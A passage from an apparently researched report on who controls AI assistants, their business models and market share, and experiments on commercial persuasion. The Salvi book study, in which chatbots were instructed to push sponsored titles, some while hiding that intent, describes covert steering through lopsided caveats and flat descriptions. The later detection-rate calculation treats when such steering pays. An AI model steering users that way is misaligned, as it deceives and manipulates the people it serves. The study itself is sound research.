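OpenAI's earlier board used its power in November 2023, when the non-profit directors dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. The directors who had pressed for safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left. The board had full legal authority throughout, but in Emerson's terms it depended on the staff far more than they depended on it, because they could take their skills elsewhere within days.

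In their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, compare this with events at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the next few months, though other causes may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, the outcome the directors had wanted to prevent.

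Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. But they count only three companies that have ever given guardians this kind of power over investors. The third is Anthropic, whose trust Fried called untested in June 2026. No publicly known case shows the trust or its directors blocking something that Anthropic wanted to do for money. This may mean that the trust is weak, but it could equally mean that management avoids proposals the trust would reject, or that the two have not yet disagreed about anything important. Outsiders can't tell from the documents which explanation is right.

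Both completed cases were public fights over a single dramatic decision. A decision to steer users toward a more expensive flight would be small, technical and probably secret, and trustees who meet occasionally might never learn of it.

### When the maker's interest and the user's differ

The behaviour documents contain the rules that bear directly on such a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own and can revise them whenever they like, without their users' agreement.

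OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told the model never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The passage, quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), counts hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints as steering. An assistant that hid a cheaper flight to earn OpenAI a commission would seem to break this rule.

But the words "of its own" arguably don't cover an assistant that promotes a product because somebody instructed it to, since it is pursuing that person's agenda. The 2025 text partly closed this gap by listing revenue for OpenAI among the goals a model must not pursue as an end in itself. But the Model Spec also has a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the operator's, then the user's. A user therefore has the least authority in a dispute over what the assistant should do, except where OpenAI has chosen to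 protect them.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that the model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

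In a conflict between OpenAI and a user, honesty and human agency both favour the user. General values may also cover cases that no list of rules anticipated, such as an agent choosing among flights that its user never sees. But they are harder to check than rules. A journalist can establish whether an assistant mentioned a commission, while reasonable people may disagree about whether it showed enough care.

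Anthropic addresses the conflict more directly in its January 2026 constitution. The company does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". The one exception is that Claude may weigh legal, financial or reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic. That is reasonable for something like defamation. Read broadly, the exception could also cover an honest but embarrassing answer about Anthropic, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

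Finke and Casper consider the wording on influence in Anthropic's constitution weaker than OpenAI's, because most of it concerns political even-handedness rather than conflicts of interest between company and user. This seems slightly unfair to Anthropic, since the constitution's line about privileging Anthropic's interests, which they quote at the start of their paper, explicitly names the company. OpenAI's rule on steering covers more kinds of manipulation, but Anthropic's is clearer about who would benefit.

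The other three companies have published much less on this question. xAI described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral", which would rule out lying for xAI's benefit but doesn't cover cases where a true and complete answer would cost the company money. Meta wrote about reducing political bias when it released its Llama 4 models. Finke and Casper found nothing on manipulation or conflicts of interest from Meta, or from Google about its Gemini models. They chose their models in April 2026, so they may have missed later statements.

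| Company | Published position on its own interest versus the user's |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No steering for the model's own agenda (2025 text); five values led by faithfulness to human intent (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | No special weight for Anthropic's interests, apart from harm that Claude's own conduct could cause it |
| xAI | General promises of truth-seeking and political neutrality |
| Meta | Statements on political bias; Finke and Casper found none on conflicts of interest |
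| Google | Finke and Casper found none |

A published rule gives users, reporters and courts something definite to compare with the assistant's conduct, though a company may ignore its own rule or treat its users well without one. Google and Meta have published little on this point that would allow such a comparison, although their assistants reach a vast number of people.

### How much the public has helped to write the rules

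In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting document overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was then using. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's version and found that it performed about as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias.

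The exercise had a small effect on the product. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3 in 2024. People outside the company brought about this change, but Anthropic alone decided to include that principle and leave out the others.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a comparable exercise, asking about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave and comparing their views with its Model Spec. The respondents mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone.

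Anthropic has since asked far more people a broader question. Daniela Amodei writes in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers could inform what the company builds, but the participants didn't draft rules or vote on them.

A good sample of a thousand people can be enough to learn what a population thinks. The main weakness of these exercises is that the company writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers, and adding participants would not fix that. For example, if the public voted to ban commissions on flights, the company would still have to agree.

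### Influence and behaviour outside the documents

Investors and suppliers can influence a company without holding votes. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, but both companies also supply Anthropic with money and computing power. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and the revenue targets are blacked out in the filed contract. Such a condition gives Anthropic a reason to earn more from its customers, and its constitution doesn't mention that reason. SpaceX, a competitor, can have similar influence because it supplies Anthropic with computing power, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month.

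The behaviour documents matter only as far as models follow them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar standing instructions. Some found that explicit values reduced unsafe answers or helped a model resolve conflicts between instructions. Others found that models did not reliably act on the values they received, and followed predefined aims such as helpfulness more dependably than aims their users had set.

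The review concerns instructions that a model reads while it is running, so it applies only partly to a constitution that a company also uses in training. It applies more directly to governments that want to regulate assistants through system prompts. Neumann and her co-authors examined a US executive order and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat these instructions as something to govern. They warn of a "false sense of control", because dictating the text of the instructions does not guarantee how the assistant will behave.

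Most developers also keep their system prompts confidential and can change them quickly. A reader of the Model Spec or Claude's constitution therefore sees the general rules, but often not the specific instructions that shape an answer. Those instructions can change, as Grok's have, without any change in who holds the votes. So Finke and Casper treated the companies' promises as claims to check, and asked the models about 206 damaging news stories.

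## Market figures and surveys: few firms, many users, how they are paid and trusted

OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. A change to the Model Spec, or to how OpenAI makes money, could therefore affect the advice given to about one in seven people worldwide.

### Counting users

A user count means little without the period it covers. Someone who opens Claude once in May counts as a monthly user for May, but as a weekly user in only one week. People who download an app may never open it, and an account may belong to someone who has stopped using it.

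The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated monthly users for May 2026 across 25 countries, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026). The research firm QuestMobile publishes monthly counts for China, which appear in CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026), HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行* (2026) and ITHome's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包* (2026).

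| Assistant | Users | What the figure counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | weekly, October 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | 1.11 billion | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini | over 1 billion | monthly, October 2026 | Alphabet |
| Gemini | 662 million | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Claude | 245 million | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Meta AI | about 60 million | monthly, May 2026 | calculated from Sensor Tower's shares |
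| Copilot (Microsoft) | about 38 million | monthly, May 2026 | calculated from Sensor Tower's shares |
| Muse | over 10 million | accounts in the US and Canada by 21 October 2026 | Meta |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 419 million | monthly, September 2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 million | monthly, June 2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | monthly, June 2026 | QuestMobile |

Adding these rows together counts many people more than once, because they use several apps. The June totals for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek sum to 679 million users, but QuestMobile found only 499 million different people using any app of this kind.

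Comparing the rows is also risky. OpenAI's weekly count exceeds Sensor Tower's monthly one, even though every weekly user is also a monthly user. Five months of growth and users in countries outside Sensor Tower's 25 may each explain part of the gap. The mismatch is clearer for DeepSeek, whose share in Sensor Tower's data implies about 77 million users worldwide, far fewer than QuestMobile counted in China alone.

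The figures for Meta AI and Copilot are probably much too low. They come from multiplying each assistant's share by the sum of all the user counts, and an estimate based on standalone apps would miss people who use an assistant inside another product. Zuckerberg told investors that people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office.

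Promotions can change user numbers quickly. In February 2026 China's largest technology companies spent heavily to attract users over the New Year holiday, and Doubao's daily users rose to more than 100 million, about four times the number at the start of the month. The Business Times' *ByteDance's AI chatbot Doubao wins China holiday battle with 100 million users* also reports that daily use of Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao fell after the peak.

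Muse's app had more than 10 million downloads in its first month or so, compared with 3.7 million for ChatGPT's mobile app over the same length of time, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Hindustan Times. The comparison is uneven because ChatGPT had been on the web for months before its app launched, so many of its users didn't need the app.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

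Sensor Tower's shares for May 2026 were 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, with five others between 1.6% and 3.3%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) of about 3,060. In December 2024, when ChatGPT had 65.3% and Gemini 18.2%, the index was at least 4,600. By this measure, concentration is high but falling fast.

An assistant's share of users includes both people who tried it once and people who consult it every hour. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measures reliance more closely by identifying each user's main assistant. She surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, recruiting them in June 2026 through the online panel Prolific and weighting their answers to match the age and education of AI users. (Zou works for Profound, which helps brands get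 noticed in AI answers.) In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for only 25%.

The gap is even wider when measured by visits. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six assistants in September 2026, and no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

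| What is counted | ChatGPT's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, 25 countries, May 2026 | 46% | about 3,060 |
| Main assistant, US users, June 2026 | 58% | about 4,100 |
| Sessions, six assistants, September 2026 | over 81% | over 6,500 |

The session figure is the most relevant to the argument that one change to an assistant can alter millions of answers, since a company influences people only when they use its product. But it probably overstates ChatGPT's position, because the six assistants don't include Copilot, Meta AI or Doubao. Adding Doubao to Sensor Tower's data would reduce ChatGPT's share of users to roughly 40% and the index to about 2,500. It's debatable whether Doubao belongs there, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China and few people choose between the two.

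By contrast, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports low concentration. On the scale used above, its index is only 360 for AI models (0.036 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1) and 540 for chips and computing power. But these figures count business relationships between companies, giving a small contract the same weight as one worth billions. The paper predicts that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration. The figures are therefore of little help in judging how many people one company can influence.

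### Using several assistants, and leaving one

Surveys suggest that between a fifth and four-fifths of users use more than one assistant, depending on the question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two in the previous six months. Its respondents came mainly from Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of them used AI almost daily. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. In January 2026, about 20% of the people who used ChatGPT on the web in a given week also used Gemini that week, according to *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market* (The Decoder, 2026).

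These results are compatible. Most people have tried a rival, fewer than half depend on one for something, and a fifth use one particular pair in the same week. None of them measures how often people put the same question to two assistants, which they would have to do to notice steering. Someone who uses Claude to write code and ChatGPT to plan holidays gets no second opinion on either task.

People do sometimes leave an assistant. ChatGPT uninstalls in the US rose to about 200% above their average in the week of 9 March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and Business Standard infers that many of those who left ChatGPT switched to Claude. That is plausible, but Sensor Tower's totals don't track individual users, and Claude's lead in downloads came before the surge in uninstalls. ChatGPT still had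 more than a billion monthly users in May.

Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible, which may have been about right for a chatbot in late 2025. But their survey came before Muse and dots, and an agent with a year of memories and a dozen connected accounts could be much harder to replace. Those two products have existed only since September 2026, so nobody can yet say how many users will leave after a year.

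Being the default seems to help an assistant, but it doesn't guarantee the largest share of users. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that about 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, Google's phone software, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's. But Gemini was also the second most downloaded assistant on iPhones in early 2026, and Google has no such advantage there. In India, where Android runs on more than 90% of smartphones, ChatGPT still led with a 45.6% share. Gemini had 31.6%, only about four points above its share across all 25 countries.

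The evidence that the phone matters is stronger in China. Phone makers' preinstalled assistants had 783 million monthly users in September, against 546 million for all the AI apps that people download themselves. But the downloaded apps grew by 82% in a year and the preinstalled assistants by 17%, which suggests that defaults do not determine what people use.

### New entrants and the models beneath them

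A new company can still attract users and money, as Instinct has. Hindustan Times reports that Instinct had raised $1.4 billion by the autumn of 2026, when it was about a year old, and that its user numbers were growing by about 10% a day. New users had to be invited by a friend or admitted from the company's waiting list. Instinct says that about half of those who sign up still use it at least weekly after the first month, and that 40% connect a credit card within three weeks.

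The company didn't give its total number of users, which makes the growth rate less informative. Growth of 10% a day can't last long, because it multiplies the number of users by 17 in a month, and it is much easier to achieve from a small base. Alibaba's Qwen app grew by 5,793% in the year to June mostly because it started with hardly any users.

Instinct also depends on other companies to reach people. Its users message it through Apple's iMessage or through WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, a direct competitor. Apple and Meta can therefore affect Instinct's access to its customers, subject to rulings by competition authorities.

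An entrant needs a model as well as a channel, and it has more models to choose from than it did a year or two ago. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, handled 172 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the week of 5 October 2026. Chinese models processed about half of them and American models 11%, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Analysts quoted in the report attribute the Chinese models' share to their low cost and to many of them being open-weight. An entrant that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change that copy.

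OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market. Large companies often buy directly from a developer, and a cheap model used for bulk work can process far more text than an expensive one used for difficult decisions. Even on OpenRouter, five models from five companies handled 48% of the tokens. So a company building a new assistant doesn't have to use a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but unless it trains its own, the assistant still depends on choices another developer made in training.

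The same is true of agents that people run themselves. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind the ranking that The Decoder describes, listed agents as a new category in early 2026. One of them, OpenClaw, is free software that runs on the user's own computer and works with models from different developers. The user controls its memory and instructions, and can replace the model if its output starts to favour somebody else. Marciniak cautions that several apparently independent models may rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, and this applies to every entrant.

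AI firms also depend on their customers. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A customer of that size can bargain over terms, and losing it would hurt Anthropic, whereas a start-up with a few thousand users has no such influence.

### Subscriptions and usage fees

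A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same however many questions she asks, but each answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for. The company therefore gains by keeping her as a subscriber and by spending less on each answer, for instance by searching fewer airlines when she asks for a flight. Neither incentive gives it a reason to favor an airline that pays it commission.

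Estimates of the share of users who pay for AI assistants vary widely. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. In Zou's survey of Americans more than a year later, 32% of ChatGPT users had a paid plan, as did 34% of Claude users and 18% of Gemini users. The worldwide share is probably well below those in Zou's survey, because the US is a rich country and members of an online panel may be unusually keen on AI assistants.

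The person who uses an assistant does not always pay for it. In the survey, only 28% of Copilot users on paid plans had bought the plan themselves, and the rest had it through an employer or school. An employer may want records of what staff ask, or limits on what the assistant will do for them. An unhappy employer can switch to another provider, but an employee usually cannot.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from fees that rise with use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that businesses pay by the token, while individuals can buy subscriptions such as Pro and Max. Usage fees give the seller a reason to favor long answers and agents that take many steps. Business customers who watch their bills weaken that incentive, since they can compare the cost of the same task on another company's model.

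### Advertising

Altman used to say that he didn't want advertising in ChatGPT, and that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy or where to go on holiday. But in January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads for adults in the US on the free plan and on Go, an $8 subscription. The Decoder reported that OpenAI promised to put ads below the answer with a clear label, not to let them influence the answer, and to keep them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers.

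OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February and had 20,000 advertisers by late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ads were available in 89 countries by OpenAI's count.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects ads is separate from the one that writes replies, so ads don't affect the answers. This design supports OpenAI's main promise. According to the report, the ad system does use the conversation to choose ads. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks for matching ads, and has a language model interpret the chat and nominate candidates.

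OpenAI's promise protects against the simplest kind of steering, in which an airline pays for a sentence in the reply, but it leaves other kinds possible. A company paid for ads has some reason to encourage conversations that advertisers want to appear beside, and a model could learn in training to bring up shopping more often, even if no ad influenced the answer. Nothing in the announcements shows that OpenAI has done this, but the promise would not clearly rule it out, and outsiders cannot inspect the training.

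OpenAI's promise not to sell conversations still lets it use them to choose ads, so an advertiser can pay to reach people who are discussing a wedding without seeing what they wrote. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI was also exploring whether it could use ChatGPT's memory to personalise ads.

Ads have brought in little money per user so far. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported on 31 August that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, and that the free service helped keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. That comes to about $1 per user per year, compared with $96 from someone on the Go plan, which also shows ads. Revenue per person who saw ads was higher, since many countries and the more expensive plans had none. Still, OpenAI has a strong reason to raise the figure, whether by showing more ads, choosing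 them more accurately or making them more persuasive. It plans ad formats that let users question an advertiser directly before buying.

Google and Meta already know how to earn much more from advertising. Google began placing ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in October 2024. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose people's ads and posts, leaving out subjects such as religion, health and political views. Meta says it does not use conversations with Muse this way for now, so a company can use what a person says differently depending on which of its assistants they talk to.

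Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* imagines a woman whose assistant offers her boxing equipment within her budget. She wonders whether the products are good or merely advertised. The campaign group predicts, from the companies' past conduct, that assistants will have far more personal data for targeting ads than search engines or social networks had. The case for advertising is that it pays for access for people who couldn't afford a subscription, and that a relevant ad can show them something they would have missed, as OpenAI says.

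### A cut of purchases

Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn money from subscriptions and from a share of the purchases it makes, according to Hindustan Times. wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026) adds advertising as a possible third source. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and their average order is over $200.

Those figures show why commissions are attractive. At the 2% fee Altman once suggested, a $200 order would bring in $4, so five such orders a month would bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription. At a 10% fee, one order a month would bring in the same amount.

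Meta is working with Walmart, Instacart and Expedia, while Amazon has kept Muse out of its shop. A user who asks Muse for the best price may therefore get only the best price among the shops that cooperate, even if nobody at Meta intends to favour a partner.

On Meta's October earnings call, Zuckerberg explained why the company wasn't charging everyone for Muse from the start. "We want to establish this Muse network," he said, because Muse would be more valuable once many people and businesses used it. He also said Meta would start to earn money from Muse "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook" because it costs more to run than the company's earlier products, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Holding off on charging everyone resembles the pattern of investing first and harvesting later in the research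 on switching costs, but a firm would also do this if it expected the product to improve as more people joined.

The Chinese company Alibaba makes the assistant Qwen and also runs large online marketplaces. Qwen's users placed nearly 200 million orders through it over the New Year holiday, including flight tickets and bubble tea, after Alibaba had spent three billion yuan on promotion that included subsidised orders. The total shows that people will let an assistant buy things for them at a discount, but not whether they would do so at full price or whether Qwen found them good deals.

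### Who experts think is at risk, and who is responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasons.

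"Power centralization" ranked fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the three risks above it, which each scored 3.49. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included centralised power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a comparable scale.

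The definition was much broader than control of assistants. It covered "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups" and the unequal distribution of benefits that could follow. An expert worried about wages or armies could have chosen it without considering chatbots at all.

The probabilities deserve less weight than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to join such a study. The experts also rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

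Their answers about responsibility were clearer. They assigned most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to centralised power. They were not asked who should control AI. The question about responsibility comes closest, but it is different, because someone may think OpenAI is responsible for preventing harm and still not want it to decide alone what counts as harm.

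### What users say and what they do

Zou asked about trust rather than control. Between 35% and 37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general. Trust in particular assistants was higher, especially among people who had used them. Among people who had heard of Claude but not used it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and 78% of users. People may come to trust an assistant by using it, or they may choose one they already trust, and a single survey can't separate the two.

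Neither explanation shows that the trust is deserved. If steering is hard to notice during a conversation, a user whose assistant steers her skillfully will report the same satisfaction as one whose assistant is honest.

The survey also tested what people would pay for by asking each respondent to make six choices between two imaginary plans. The plans differed in price and in whether people would review the conversations, the company would train on them, and answers would contain sponsored content. On average, respondents valued having no human reviewers at $11.20 a month, no sponsored answers at $6.46, and no training at $2.97. Meta's quiet use of contractors to place some of Muse's calls raised a concern similar to human review, which respondents disliked most of the three.

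Participants in the experiment valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, or about $78 a year, many times what OpenAI was earning per user from ads. That figure may be too high, because nobody had to spend the money and "sponsored content" in an answer sounds worse than a labelled ad below it. If it is accurate, it suggests that most American users would be better off paying a few dollars to avoid ads. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor.

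People's behavior suggests a weaker dislike of ads. The share of US users leaving ChatGPT each month rose from 12.7% in January to 14.5% in April, as ads arrived, but the Department of War agreement came in the same period and may explain some or all of the increase. ChatGPT's sessions began to grow again in July, as ads spread to more countries.

The same gap appears with privacy. More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better protection. Those who knew the training policy used more protective settings, and knowing it predicted this better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that the problem is mostly a lack of information. Her data fit that explanation, but people who care enough to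 change their settings may also be the ones who look up the policy.

Surveys are weakest at measuring whether assistants steer people's choices. People can say that they dislike sponsored answers, but they don't know which ones they failed to recognise and can't say reliably whether a recommendation changed what they bought. To measure that effect, researchers have to give similar people different assistants and compare their choices.

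## Experiments on people: how far an assistant can move its users

### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the clearest test so far of whether an assistant can steer what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time. They preregistered both of their experiments, recording their methods and predictions before collecting any data.

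A January 2026 experiment compared three groups. The first used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second asked a chatbot, which showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third used the same chatbot with an added instruction to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

In February the researchers tried two variations on the persuading chatbot. Some people were warned that it would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each product. Others used a version instructed to hide that it was promoting anything. Everyone who used a chatbot got one of five models at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2.

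| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
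| Persuading chatbot, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Adding one instruction to the chatbot changed the choices of about a third of the people who used it, even though the chat window, the catalogue and the models stayed the same. This supports the claim that a builder's purposes matter more than the device. But a search page and a chat window are two interfaces on the same computer, so the result may not extend to speakers or glasses.

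The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. Salvi and colleagues also examined the models' tactics. The models praised sponsored books lavishly almost every time, but the amount of praise didn't predict which book a person chose. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Outright false claims were rare. An assistant selling flights could do the same by mentioning that the $600 flight has a tight connection and then describing the $1,350 one at length. Every statement might be true, so fact-checking would not expose the steering. However, the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link between tactics and choices is only a correlation.

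Hiding the promotion made it less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that persuaded openly raised the sponsored share by 34 points, and the one that hid its promotion raised it by 14. Most of the difference came from the more even-handed descriptions written by the chatbot that hid its promotion.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. That seems generous, since most people in every group took the dollar. But people who had talked to a persuading chatbot valued their choice no less than the others did, and most of those who kept their book still wanted it after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

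Choosing the sponsored books at random also limits what the experiment can show about harm. People who took a sponsored book lost little, because it was as likely to suit them as any other. A real seller would pay most to promote the products that earn it the most, and these may be worse value for the buyer. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and the experiment tested only one kind of cheap product in a single session.

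### "Sponsored" labels and warnings

Labels and a warning reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one. People who saw the labels still chose sponsored books 29 points more often than people who used the neutral chatbot, so the labels did not remove most of the persuasive effect.

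Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not conclude that the chatbot's arguments were a sales pitch. Some people may not even see a label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) put product placements into a chatbot's answers and tested the chatbot on 179 people. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" notice said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. With the better of the two models, people rated answers containing unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers with none. The groups had only about 30 people each and the models are now old, but the results are consistent with those of the later, much larger book experiment.

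In two studies, warning people about an AI system also did not detectably reduce its influence on them. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from an AI system that the researchers had biased. Their views moved toward the system's position, and telling them about the bias before or after the task made no difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect.

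More encouragingly, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that a brief lesson gave people some protection. Teaching people how AI persuades may help more than simply telling them a system is biased, but the book experiment didn't test a lesson, only a warning and labels.

Salvi and colleagues tested recommendations shaped by a sponsor, which OpenAI has promised not to allow. Their results therefore don't show that the labels on ChatGPT's advertisements fail, but they suggest that if a company broke such a promise, labeling the recommendation would do little to protect its users.

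### Detection rates in the commission example

In the invented example of the two flights, steering pays unless the chance that the user notices, multiplied by the firm's loss when that happens, exceeds $75. The book experiment gives a rough idea of that chance. Among people who used the persuading chatbot, 22.3% noticed any bias, and when the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% did. The loss needed to deter the firm is then

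$75 / 0.223 ≈ $336 for open persuasion, and

$75 / 0.146 ≈ $514 for hidden persuasion.

At $20 a month, those sums equal about 17 and 26 months of subscription fees.

These figures are only an illustration, because people choosing a free book have little reason to be suspicious. Someone about to pay an extra $750 would probably check another website first, which would raise the chance of detection. But the researchers asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias, which no airline or assistant is likely to do. Some of the people who said yes may have been guessing. The detection scores imply that about one person in ten also reported bias in the groups where the system only put sponsored books first, and those people mostly named the wrong books. Users who do notice bias may also keep using the assistant anyway.

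The calculation also assumes that steering always works. If it worked only as often as in the book experiment, the average gain per user would be about $26 for open persuasion and $10 for hidden persuasion. The losses needed to deter the firm would fall to about $116 and $71, respectively. On these assumptions, hiding the persuasion makes steering easier to deter, because it reduces the firm's gain proportionally more than it reduces the chance of being caught. A firm that could hide its intent without losing so much persuasive power would not face that trade-off.

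### Debating champions and professional canvassers

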